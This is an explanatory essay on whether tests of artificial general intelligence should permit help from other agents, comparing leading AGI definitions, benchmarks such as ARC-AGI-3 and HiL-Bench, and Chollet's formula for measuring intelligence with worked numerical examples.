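# Should a test of artificial general intelligence allow help from other agents?

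## What counts as help, and three ways a test can treat it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth of human mental ability. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind. Of the many definitions proposed since, some emphasize what a system can already do and others how well it learns.

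A definition of AGI describes what such a system would be. A test is a set of tasks with rules for taking it, and a good result is only evidence that the system fits the definition. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes a series of AGI tests, distinguishes between the two. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to pick up any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. The test of the same name consists of small puzzle games that come without instructions. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% on the test, but the foundation's report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, does not call the model AGI, because games with fixed rules and definite goals cover so little of what the real world demands.

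A definition of artificial general intelligence can leave open what help is allowed, but the designers of a test must decide whether the test-taker gets instructions, whether it may look things up and whether it may ask anyone.

### Kinds of help

Help is anything another agent, human or AI, contributes to a system's success. Much of it is preparation, given long before the test. Large language models learn by predicting the next word of text that people wrote. Hillier, Tan and Jiang count this as a form of imitation in *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents*. OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on more than 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a twelve-year-old has encountered perhaps 100 million. So no language model is strictly unaided, and a tester can at most rule out preparation for the particular test. Such preparation is often built into the harness, the software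 that supplies a model's inputs, memory, tools and instructions. An engineer who knows the puzzles can write a harness that contains much of the solution. The ARC Prize Foundation objects that a score earned this way partly measures the engineer.

Instruction means telling a system how the task works or what to do. For *Witness* (2026), a suite of puzzle games with hidden rules, researchers wrote a card for each of eight games explaining its mechanics and how to win. They gave the cards to Anthropic's model Opus 5. To check whether any sensible-sounding text would help as much, they also ran the model with general advice of the same length about observing and testing hypotheses. The model scored 97.8 with the rules, 34.1 points higher than with the general advice, on a scale that compares its number of moves with a human player's. A second model still had substantial difficulty when given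 the rules, so playing well evidently takes more than knowing how a game works.

In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, distinguish this from advice, which a teacher can give without performing the task. For a language model, a demonstration is usually a few worked examples in the prompt. *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning* (2025) sorts questions into those a model can answer without examples, those it can answer only with examples, and those it fails either way.

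Feedback is a response to something the system has already done. Hillier and colleagues give the example of a pupil who writes 18 + 17 = 25. A teacher can mark the sum wrong, supply the right answer (35), or point out that the pupil forgot to carry the ten. If the teacher only marks it wrong, the pupil still has nearly all the work to do. Supplying the answer solves this sum but may not help with the next one, while pointing out the missed carry could prevent the same mistake in every later sum. But when a game moves on to the next level after a correct move, no other agent has helped, because the player has only seen a consequence of its own action.

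Delegation is having another agent do all or part of the task without learning to do it oneself. The clear cases involve an outside expert. Arcgentica, a harness from Symbolica AI, is a less clear case. Its top-level model never acts in the game directly, but assigns jobs to other models and reads their summaries. Together, the models solved all three public ARC-AGI-3 games that the foundation had released early. Whether this is delegation depends on what counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system as a whole, with its built-in tools and modules. By that standard, the subordinate models are part of the test-taker, but a call to another company's model during the test would be help.

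### When help comes, and from whom

Najar and Chetouani distinguish general advice, which a teacher can give before learning starts, from contextual advice, which depends on the state of the task and so has to be given while the learner is working. Contextual advice is guidance if it concerns the next action and feedback if it concerns a past one. The *Witness* rule cards are general advice. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of adventure games, includes an example of contextual advice. Its designers cut complete walkthroughs into hints, one set for each milestone in a game, and released a hint only when the model had made no progress for a set number of steps.

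Releasing hints this way is close to what a patient human helper would do, but it makes scores harder to compare because the players that get stuck most also receive the most help. Giving everyone the same hints at the start avoids this problem, but it tells some players what they would have found out for themselves.

Help may come from a person or another AI, and in practice the two mix. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent can put questions to a tool named ask_human. Despite the tool's name, a language model responds. It compares the question with a list that human annotators prepared, then returns either the matching answer or the words "irrelevant question". This makes the test more repeatable than it would be with live human helpers.

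### Memory and tools

A system that consults its own notes is not getting help, since no other agent has contributed anything. The borderline case is memory that somebody else engineered. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. In the first, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The second preserved its hidden reasoning from move to move and condensed the history when it grew too long. At the same reasoning effort ("high"), the model scored 54.8% in the first harness and 99.9% in the second. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar jump for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. According to the company, the official harness of the time discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game afresh every turn.

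Nobody added facts about the games in either case. The better harness kept the model's own thinking, which is a reason to treat it as memory. But OpenAI's engineers designed the mechanism and trained their models to work with it, which is a general kind of preparation. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels the harness used for each.

Passive tools are another separate case, because a calculator runs the same procedure for whoever presses the keys and isn't an agent that knows something about the task and passes it on. It can still change a score, and Burnell and colleagues worry that testing a model together with its tools is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

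Internet search is harder to classify. Burnell and colleagues imagine a test of memory for historical events, on which a system that looks up the answers shows only that it can search. Whether it has also received help depends on whether learning from written material counts as learning from others, and researchers disagree about that. De Felice, Hamilton and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from others is good, with others is better*, give reading a history book as an example of learning alone. Hillier and colleagues adopt a definition on which learning is social if another individual "or their products" influenced it, which surely includes books. For a test, the sensible dividing line is whether the material is about the specific task. An encyclopedia is then a tool and a walkthrough of the puzzle game is instruction, and a search can turn up either. ARC Prize keeps web search off in its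 own evaluations, though its reason is that a model's queries could leak the secret puzzles.

### Learning alone and learning from others

Individual learning is learning from one's own exploration of a task and its consequences. Biologists also call it asocial learning or trial-and-error learning, among other names, according to *Social behavior mediates the use of social and personal information*, a study of wild jays. Social learning is learning from other agents by watching them, being taught by them, or taking their advice and feedback. De Felice and colleagues divide social learning by what passes between teacher and learner. An observer only attends to the teacher, while an imitator also copies. In interactive learning, both send signals, so a teacher who sees the learner frown can try another explanation. A fixed set of hints can't adapt in this way, so a learner's success with one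 may be a poor guide to what it could do with a good tutor.

De Felice and colleagues add that social learning has occurred only if it leaves an enduring change in what the learner knows or does. Delegation does not meet this condition, and following a leader sometimes does not either. Hillier and colleagues describe a navigation experiment by Bhoopchand and colleagues (2023) in which agents that naively copied an expert did well while the expert was present but failed once it was gone. The researchers got better results when they gave the agents a memory and a bias towards attending to the expert, varied the surroundings, and had the expert drop out during training. An agent that scores high with help may therefore have learned a lot or nothing.

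### Three rules and three systems

In an unaided test, such as ARC-AGI-3, the system gets no help while the test is running. Players of ARC-AGI-3 receive no instructions and have to infer even the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation tries to use the same procedure for people and machines so that neither has extra information or strategy.

A help-permitting test allows help and scores only the result. ARC Prize comes close to this in its rules for outside teams that want a score verified. Their programs may use the internet and call other companies' AI services, as long as anyone can buy access to those services, the run costs no more than $10,000, and it finishes within 12 hours. The whole run must be automatic, so a human expert cannot step in halfway.

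In a help-scoring test, the designers supply controlled help and score how well the system seeks or uses it. For HiL-Bench, a test of this type, Trinh and colleagues removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each of a set of software and database tasks, then scored agents on recovering them without asking unnecessary questions. They also ran every model with all the information supplied, which separates the ability to do the work from the ability to notice that something is missing. With three attempts at each database task in both conditions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 90.7% of the time when it had all the information and 39.3% when it had to ask.

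The choice between these rules can decide which system looks best. Suppose three systems, A, B and C, are tested on an unfamiliar puzzle game scored from 0 to 100. A and B can each play alone or with one fixed set of hints. C cannot play, but it passes each puzzle to an expert and enters the expert's answer.

| System | Score alone | Score with help | Form of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 65 | Fixed hints |
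| B | 30 | 85 | The same hints |
| C | 0 | 100 | An expert solves each puzzle |

B has a fairly close real counterpart in the results of *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of 70 games in which the player must discover the rules. Unaided, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 of the games and Opus 5 beat 50. When researchers told Gemini the rules, it beat 69.

An unaided test puts A first, then B, then C. If the rule is help-permitting, and each system uses the help in the table, the order turns upside down: C has 100, B has 85 and A trails with 65. (A and B might do as well as C if they too could reach the expert and thought to ask, which is one reason such scores are hard to read.)

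Suppose the designers of a help-scoring test supply the hints but no expert. B gains 55 points and A gains 5. C can only forward puzzles, so assume it stays at 0, which makes the ranking B, A, C. If the designers had allowed the expert and subtracted one column from the other, C would have ranked first with a gain of 100, without having learned anything about the game. The designers therefore have to decide what help to offer before the test begins.

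Each system comes first under one of the rules. Someone who only wants the puzzles solved would pick C, though the expert may deserve the credit. A's supporters can point out that it discovered more of the game by itself than B or C did. B's supporters can reply that people rarely start a new job without a colleague to explain it, and that B benefited far more from the explanation than A did. The table doesn't show whether B could solve new puzzles once the hints were removed. Even if it did, we still wouldn't know which ranking, if any, reflects general intelligence.

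## What leading definitions of AGI say about help

A definition of AGI could settle which of the three systems comes first if it stated what a system must accomplish without help from other agents. Most definitions are vague about this. Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what "conditions of access and effort". Those conditions include any help the system gets from other agents.

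Four leading definitions of AGI set different standards, but all are mainly about what a system can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter, the oldest of the four, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), replaced the single threshold with a scale. A "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most mental tasks, and an "Exceptional AGI" does as well as the top 1%. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) set the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and specified a battery of tests for it. Burnell and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten faculties and compare a system with a sample of people on each. By contrast, François Chollet built the definition behind ARC-AGI-3 around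 the efficiency of learning.

### Autonomy

Only OpenAI's definition requires autonomy, and the charter doesn't explain the word. It could mean that nobody has to supervise each step or, much more strictly, that nobody else contributes anything. The strict reading would hold the system to a harder condition than the people it is supposed to outperform, since accountants ask clients for missing receipts and surgeons work in teams. The newer *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), keeps AGI as the company's mission without defining it, and mentions autonomy only as something users need. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft have also considered AGI to be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. By that measure help wouldn't matter, because the profit is the same whoever did the work.

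Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, gives two reasons for requiring autonomy. An employer gains little from a system that needs micromanaging, and a system that can't perform without human cognition is presumably not "a complete cognitive entity". The first reason depends on how much help the system needs, since answering one question a day would take almost none of a manager's time. The second applies to any system that depends on human cognition, but it would count against people too, because hardly anyone could do a skilled job if nobody had ever taught them or answered their questions.

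Hawkins proposes a test that is more lenient than this argument. In a simulated office job, the system processes documents by the rules in a job manual. In a few cases the rules conflict, and the system has to request more information or refer the case to its manager. The easiest of three prompts names the rules that may conflict and tells the system that it will sometimes have to ask or refer. The second names the rules but leaves out that warning, and the hardest just tells the system to follow the manual. So a system shows the most autonomy by working out for itself when to ask for help.

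Morris and colleagues leave autonomy out of their definition of AGI. They treat it as a choice that designers and users make when deploying a system, and rate it on a separate scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (a fully autonomous agent). A highly capable system can run at a low level of autonomy, much as a learner might take a driving test in a car without self-driving. At level 4, the AI leads the work while a person gives guidance and feedback or does some subtasks. Level 5 needs no continuous oversight, but they still expect a system that "knows when to consult humans". They match OpenAI's definition to Exceptional AGI, which is also the lowest capability level at which they think full autonomy is likely to work.

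The two most recent definitions don't require autonomy either. Hendrycks and colleagues give separate names to AI that can sustain itself indefinitely and AI that makes human labor obsolete, and they think such systems could arrive before or after AGI. Burnell and colleagues note that the 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence* included "autonomous self-control" in its definition, but their own ten faculties don't include autonomy. The closest is executive functions, which include setting goals and planning.

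### Learning from others, and asking them

Morris and colleagues want a definition of AGI to focus on capabilities, not processes. It follows that a skill counts the same whether the system discovered it alone or learned it from a tutor. They do require metacognition, meaning knowledge and control of one's own thinking. A general system must be able to learn new tasks and know when to ask a person for clarification or assistance. They suggest a future AGI benchmark should test both abilities, along with theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want.

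Their reason for testing whether a system knows when to ask is that this ability supports good interaction with people and alignment, the effort to make AI act as people intend. That is a good reason to want the ability, but it doesn't show that asking is part of general intelligence, since a system that never needed to ask might be just as capable. A better argument is that real tasks often lack information that only somebody else has, such as a customer's unstated preference, and reasoning alone can't reliably recover it. Trinh and colleagues created this situation by removing necessary details from coding tasks.

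Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), cited in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), object that the scale has only two categories of generality, "narrow" and "general". If asking for help is a prerequisite for generality, a system that learns very well on its own but never asks for help has no obvious place on the scale.

The other extreme is a system that passes everything on. Morris and colleagues class Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where software can hand small jobs to human workers, as "General Non-AI", at level 0 of their performance scale. It covers a wide range of tasks, but people do the thinking. System C, which forwards every puzzle to an expert, surely belongs there too. But that classification is hard to justify by capabilities alone, because seen from outside, C solves the puzzles. Distinguishing C from a capable system requires looking at who did the work, which is a question about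 process. Morris and colleagues also don't specify how much a system may delegate before it stops counting as AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues base their definition on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which classifies human mental abilities using more than a century of data on which psychological test scores rise and fall together. They derive ten abilities from it, each worth 10 points out of 100, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and speed. None of the ten is specifically social, but some include social skills. Reasoning includes theory of mind, for example, and vision includes recognizing emotion in faces.

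Several of their tests nevertheless depend on someone teaching or correcting the system. In one, a tester teaches it a procedure for cleaning a certain type of dataset, with steps such as removing the outliers from one column and encoding another with a given dictionary. After a week's worth of other experiences, the system must carry out the procedure from memory when told to clean a dataset of that type. In another, a user states or corrects a preference, such as always using the Oxford comma, and a week later the tester checks whether the system still follows it without a reminder. In a third, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the system sorts cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning, and it learns only whether each choice was right. It earns the credit if it makes fewer than 15 errors in total.

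Each of these is worth a single point, but the first two belong to long-term memory storage, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero when the paper came out. Those models scored 27 and 57 overall. OpenAI now has newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, but the paper's comment on the zero applies to any model: a system with 90 points overall and none for storage would have a form of amnesia. It could need the same lesson again a day after following it perfectly.

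Burnell and colleagues give other agents a larger role. Eight of their ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of these. Learning can come from "experience, study, or instruction", so being taught counts as much as finding things out alone. An appendix lists six kinds of learning: forming concepts, associating events, learning from reward and punishment, watching others, practicing, and acquiring language. Only the entry on observational learning refers to another agent, and there is no entry for instruction.

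Asking for help has no entry either. This is odd, because Morris, Dafoe and Legg co-wrote both DeepMind papers, and the earlier one made asking for help a prerequisite for generality. The abilities it draws on are listed under two faculties. Metacognition includes knowing one's limitations, estimating how likely one is to be right, and choosing a learning strategy, such as stopping studying what one already knows well. Social cognition includes theory of mind and the social skills of cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion.

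A system that was good at all of this could presumably ask for help well, but it might not ask. Burnell and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it tends to do, and their taxonomy leaves out tendencies, including how a system communicates and interacts with people. A system that knows it is unsure but guesses anyway would therefore still get full marks for judging its own confidence.

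### What a test-taker may use

OpenAI's charter doesn't include a test for AGI, so it has no rule about outside resources. If the test were simply to put a system to work, the system would presumably get whatever a human in the same job gets, including colleagues.

Morris and colleagues want test tasks to resemble things people value in real life, though they don't propose a benchmark. They leave open whether the people an AI is compared with should have tools, perhaps AI-powered ones, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. The same reasoning would let an office worker consult a colleague, though they don't extend it to that case.

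Hendrycks and colleagues are much stricter. They object to what they call "capability contortions", in which a strength or an outside resource makes up for a missing ability and creates an illusion of generality. Their main example is a model that improves its answers by searching for facts it misremembers. The search hides the model's inability to reliably retrieve what it learned in training, and its lack of a memory that updates with its own experience. They consider the lack of such a memory more serious, because looking up facts in a database is no substitute for remembering months of work with a particular person.

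Another contortion uses no outside resource. Users can put a project's whole history into the model's context window, the text it can take in at once, instead of relying on the model to remember it. This is expensive, and it fails when a task takes weeks.

The testers therefore switch off external tools when testing commonsense, arithmetic, textual working memory, long-term storage and hallucinations (invented facts). They also run the storage tests in a new session, so that what the system was taught is no longer in the prompt. The paper doesn't discuss a system with an expert on call, but its objection to using search in place of memory applies more strongly to such a system, because an expert can substitute for almost any ability.

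They make an exception for current affairs, where the system may search for answers to questions such as who is president of the United States. Without search, a model can't know what has happened since its training. But a well-educated adult usually already knows the answer from following the news. By their own argument, then, search here makes up for a memory that doesn't update.

People use diaries and phone calls, and nobody thinks less of them for it. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that such workarounds are brittle, so it matters a great deal whether the resource will still be available when the system needs it.

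Burnell and colleagues propose a three-stage protocol in which the designer of each test chooses the resources. First, the system attempts a broad set of tasks covering all ten faculties. The tasks should target specific abilities, vary in difficulty and format, stay private so that no system has trained on them, and pass an independent audit. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, the researchers calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty. They report each faculty separately instead of giving a total, so strong reasoning can't make up for poor social cognition. If the system lags behind people in even one faculty, it doesn't match the generality of human intelligence.

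The protocol requires people and systems to work under the same conditions, with the same instructions, response format, tools and any worked examples. This rules out comparing a model that can search the web with people who can't. It doesn't settle whether to allow help, since a test can be equally fair if everyone works alone or if everyone can ask others. The protocol already permits some help, because it allows worked examples. The same conditions don't always provide equal help, since three examples may be plenty for a person and too few for a model, or the other way round.

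The rule is harder to apply to a live tutor, who gives every learner a different lesson. Designers would have to treat access to the same tutor as the same condition, and accept that some learners will benefit more than others.

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by removing the teacher before the system has to use what it learned. This is a sensible way to check for the enduring change that De Felice and colleagues require of social learning, but the system gets no credit for asking a good question during the lesson. Designers who follow Burnell and colleagues could test observational learning in a similar way, by showing a recording of someone performing a task and then having the test-taker try it alone. They would still need another agent to test cooperation properly. When the framework by Burnell and colleagues came out, Google opened a public contest to design tests for the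 five faculties with the largest gaps in evaluation, including learning, metacognition and social cognition, so such tests may yet appear.

| Definition | Requires autonomy? | Counts learning from others? | Outside resources during testing? | Credits social learning but tests alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (charter) | Yes, without defining it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No tests |
| Morris and colleagues | No, autonomy has a separate scale | Yes, by any route; knowing when to ask is a prerequisite | Undecided | No benchmark yet |
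| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Yes, in tests of remembering lessons and corrections | Tools off in many tests, search on for current affairs | Yes: the lesson comes first, and the system works alone later |
| Burnell and colleagues | No | Yes, through instruction and observation | Depends on the test, but the same for people and systems | Possibly: designers may test learning alone, and no entry covers asking for help |

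## The case for testing a system alone

The four definitions compared above leave a test designer fairly free to allow help or forbid it. François Chollet's definition, with its emphasis on efficient learning, supplies most of the argument for an unaided test. The argument goes like this:

- A developer can buy skill for a system with prior knowledge, practice or help.
- A score earned with help therefore mixes the helper's ability with the learner's.
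- General intelligence shows where nobody can supply the answer.
- So a test of general intelligence should be unaided.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues at length that developers can "buy" skill for a system with training data or built-in knowledge. The other steps in the case for testing a system alone fit the paper's general approach, but Chollet never proposes a ban on help, and some passages count against one.

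### Buying skill

Chollet is willing to infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because people have to learn the game, but the inference fails for machines. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran on knowledge and search procedures that its programmers had written. According to Chollet, neither the program nor what its builders learned from making it was useful beyond similar board games.

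Practice, like built-in knowledge, can make a system skilled without making it good at generalizing. Chollet imagines a lookup table that pairs situations with good actions and treats any new situation like the nearest stored one. The table barely generalizes, but with unlimited samples it would master any video game, because some stored situation would always be close enough. OpenAI Five, a system that plays the team game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play when it beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, players well below that level took only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

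The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something similar happened to its first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In both, the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The foundation kept the scored puzzles secret, which stops a model from memorizing them. But a developer can have a model write millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. *ARC-AGI-3* reports one clue that models had seen such data. The tests encode colors as numbers, and the foundation's prompt mentioned neither the test's name nor the code. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think still correctly reasoned that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, though it doesn't show how much they raised its score.

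The claim that developers can supply a system with skill therefore seems safe for any task they can anticipate. Chollet lists only two sources of that skill, prior knowledge and training data, but most help is one or the other. For example, a harness that contains half the solution is prior knowledge, and a hint given during the test is very concentrated training data.

### The helper's share of the score

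Chollet makes the same complaint about IQ-test puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation makes about harnesses. If an engineer solves such a puzzle and writes the solution as a program, he writes, "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's". In the 1960s, a program named ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests, but Chollet thinks its developer had effectively solved them first.

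Chollet separates two kinds of generalization. A system shows "system-centric" generalization when it handles situations it has not encountered before, and "developer-aware" generalization when its developers had not encountered them either. Developers can inflate the system-centric kind by building in their own knowledge, so Chollet wants tests to measure the developer-aware kind. The same reasoning applies to a helper during the test. If the helper already knows the game, a good result partly reflects the helper's knowledge.

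An assisted score mixes the system's contribution with the helper's, which is a good reason to want a solo score but a weaker reason to discard the assisted one. If every system gets the same fixed hints, the hints alone can't explain why one system outscores another, and a second run without them shows how much they added. The two contributions are much harder to separate when the helper is a live expert, because a high score may mean only that the expert worked harder.

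### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. His formula for this efficiency can be used to check how help from other agents affects a system's score.

Each task has a training phase and an evaluation phase. In training, the system responds to practice situations, receives feedback and updates itself. At the end it produces a "skill program", a fixed program that performs only that task. In the evaluation phase, the skill program faces new situations by itself. For example, if the system is software that trains neural networks to play games, the skill program is the trained network for one game. Chollet attributes intelligence to the training software and only skill to the network.

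In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system is

$$
I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]
$$

*T* is a task, and the average is over all tasks in the chosen scope, such as those that matter to people. *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and *ω* is the value someone places on solving it. *C* is a curriculum, one possible course of training with all its situations, responses and feedback, and *p* is the probability of that curriculum. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system to skill level *θ*, so a system that reaches it half the time gets about half the credit.

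The fraction at the end is the most important part of the definition. Its three terms depend on algorithmic complexity, *H*, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a particular output. *H*(X | Y) is the length of the shortest program that produces X when given Y. *Sol* is the shortest skill program that solves the task.

- **Priors (*P*)** are the share of *Sol* that the system already contains when training starts: *H*(Sol) minus *H*(Sol | starting system), divided by *H*(Sol).
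- **Experience (*E*)** is the relevant new information that training offers. Each step adds *H*(Sol | system) minus *H*(Sol | system, data from that step), and Chollet divides the total by *H*(Sol).
- **Generalization difficulty (*GD*)** is the share of *Sol* still missing for someone who has the starting system and the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training: *H*(Sol | that program, starting system) divided by *H*(Sol).

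Chollet's formula defines generalization difficulty as the share of the solution that the training program leaves unexplained. He describes it in prose as the share the program "explains", but only the formula's version fits the rest of the paper. The difficulty is zero if what worked in training also works in the evaluation. Only relevant knowledge counts as priors, so if a system knows a great deal about French cooking, that knowledge barely lowers its score when the task is a sliding puzzle.

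### A hint in numbers

In one possible puzzle, the player slides tiles into slots. Each tile belongs in the slot of its own color, unless the board has a striped border, in which case it belongs in the opposite slot. None of the practice boards has a striped border, but half the evaluation boards do. A flexible player could still solve the striped boards by trying the other slot when a tile bounces back.

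Suppose *Sol* is 100 bits long (a real one would be far longer). The system starts with 20 of those bits, which cover objects and colors. Practice can supply another 40. The last 40 cover the stripes, and the system can't get them from what it starts with or from solving every practice board. So *P* is 0.2, *E* is 0.4 and *GD* is 0.4, and the fraction is 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67.

Now a teacher reveals the rule about stripes, which is worth 30 bits. In the everyday sense, this cuts the remaining difficulty from 40 bits to 10. Its effect on the formula depends on how the system receives the rule.

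| How the system gets the rule | Priors | Experience | Difficulty | Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| The teacher states it during practice | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| The teacher adds striped boards to the practice | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| An engineer writes it in beforehand | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

The fraction falls in every case because the system needed more information to reach the same skill. Of the teacher's options, adding striped boards lowers the fraction most. It raises experience and also lowers *GD*, since a player now has to know the exception to play perfectly on the practice boards. A stated hint raises experience but leaves *GD* unchanged, because Chollet calculates *GD* from the practice situations and ignores anything a teacher says about them. This looks like a quirk of the definition, since a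 player who has heard the rule has as little left to work out as one who has seen it applied.

The table also assumes that the player always reaches the required skill. Suppose instead that it succeeds only half the time without the hint, but always succeeds with the stated hint. The probability in front of the fraction then lowers the score without help to 0.33, while the score with the hint stays at 0.44, so telling the system the rule raises its measured intelligence.

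### What the definition implies about teachers

Chollet's definition counts a teacher's information against the learner but doesn't exclude the teacher. Chollet writes that a curriculum "can model both teaching and active learning", and that a better one leads to "greater expressed intelligence". A bit of relevant information counts equally against the learner whether it came from a teacher or from the learner's own experiments.

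A slow learner may even need less experience, as Chollet's formula counts it, with a tutor than without one. The formula counts the same information each time the system receives it, until the system absorbs it. If one system gets everything it needs from the first ten steps of a course and another needs a hundred steps, the formula counts ten for the first and a hundred for the second. A teacher who finds an explanation that works at once would spare the slow learner most of those hundred steps.

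The original ARC test also gave the test-taker some help. Puzzles came with 3.3 worked examples on average, and the test-taker had three tries at each answer and learned after each try whether it was right. Chollet thought even this was too restrictive. In his preferred version, the test-taker would keep asking for new inputs, proposing solutions and receiving feedback until it could solve the puzzle reliably, and its score would depend on how much feedback it had needed. Another suggestion was a "teacher" program that invents tasks that are challenging for each learner but within its reach.

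Delegation is different, since the formula has no term for an outsider who does the task. System C in the earlier example forwards every puzzle to an expert. If the expert counts as part of the system, C holds the whole solution from the start. Its priors are then about 1 and its generalization difficulty about 0, so its intelligence is about 0. If the expert doesn't count, C never produces a program that can play. C scores near zero either way, which seems right.

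The main obstacle to giving every system a teacher and adjusting scores for the help is practical. No general method can calculate *H*, so nobody can say how many bits a particular hint is worth to a particular system. Chollet admits that fully quantifying prior knowledge would also be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems that start with similar priors. The same approach to help would be to give every system the same amount, and no help is the easiest amount to reproduce. This is a strong argument for unaided tests as measuring instruments, but it doesn't show that learning from a teacher is any less intelligent than learning alone.

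The argument also assumes that a test should measure how efficiently a system learns. One of the two speakers in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is a sign of it. Chollet claims little more than that, and offers his definition as a useful one among many that may be valid.

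### Problems nobody can solve for you

The remaining premise is that a system shows general intelligence when nobody can supply the answer. In nearly every test, the designers know the solutions but withhold them to imitate a situation where no help exists. They have a good reason to do so. Chollet wants to know how a system copes with circumstances that its creators did not foresee, and there may be nobody to ask in such circumstances.

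But help is often less than the full answer. The mathematician Marcel Grossmann introduced Albert Einstein to the geometry he needed for general relativity, though Grossmann did not have the theory himself. People also use most of their intelligence on problems that somebody else has already solved, such as learning to drive or filling in a tax return. Solving a problem that nobody else has solved is excellent evidence of intelligence, but requiring it would exclude almost all humans.

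### Training data as inherited help

A deeper objection is that no language model is ever really alone, because its training data contains other people's work. Even when a test forbids outside help, the model can still use what it learned from that work.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They argue that large models are better understood as inventions like writing, print and markets, which let people use information others have gathered, than as intelligent agents. On their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training. In *AI as Social Technology*, a follow-up from May 2026, Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to treat large models as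 agents in the making.

Farrell and colleagues expect that models could find patterns across human writing that are "invisible to any particular human", and they see no reason in principle why some future artificial system could not discover truths about the world as people do. Their position is more careful than the claim that models only pass on what people already know, which is how the view is sometimes summarized.

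Chollet's formula suggests a reply. Training data is part of the starting system, so it counts as priors, but only as far as it bears on the task. A designer can therefore let a model keep all its training data and choose tasks on which that data is little help. The ARC puzzles take this approach. They avoid words and cultural symbols and assume only "core knowledge", the basic expectations about objects, agents, small numbers and space that people seem to be born with. The designer still has to keep puzzles of the same type out of the training data, and the Gemini episode suggests that this is difficult.

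A second weakness of the reply is that nobody knows how to separate a language model's knowledge from its ways of reasoning. Chollet distinguishes knowledge about the world, which a test should control for, from the strategies by which a person learns, which Chollet says are intelligence itself. In people, both are partly innate. A language model gets most of its knowledge and many of its ways of reasoning from the same human text. If it checks its guesses because it has read many examples of people checking theirs, it is unclear whether it has inherited an answer or an ability. A test that controls for knowledge can't settle this, since the model brings its habits of reasoning to every task.

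### Removing the inheritance

In Go, researchers were able to test how a system performs without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from the games of strong human players and then by playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given the rules but no human games, and started with random moves. David Silver and colleagues reported in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none.

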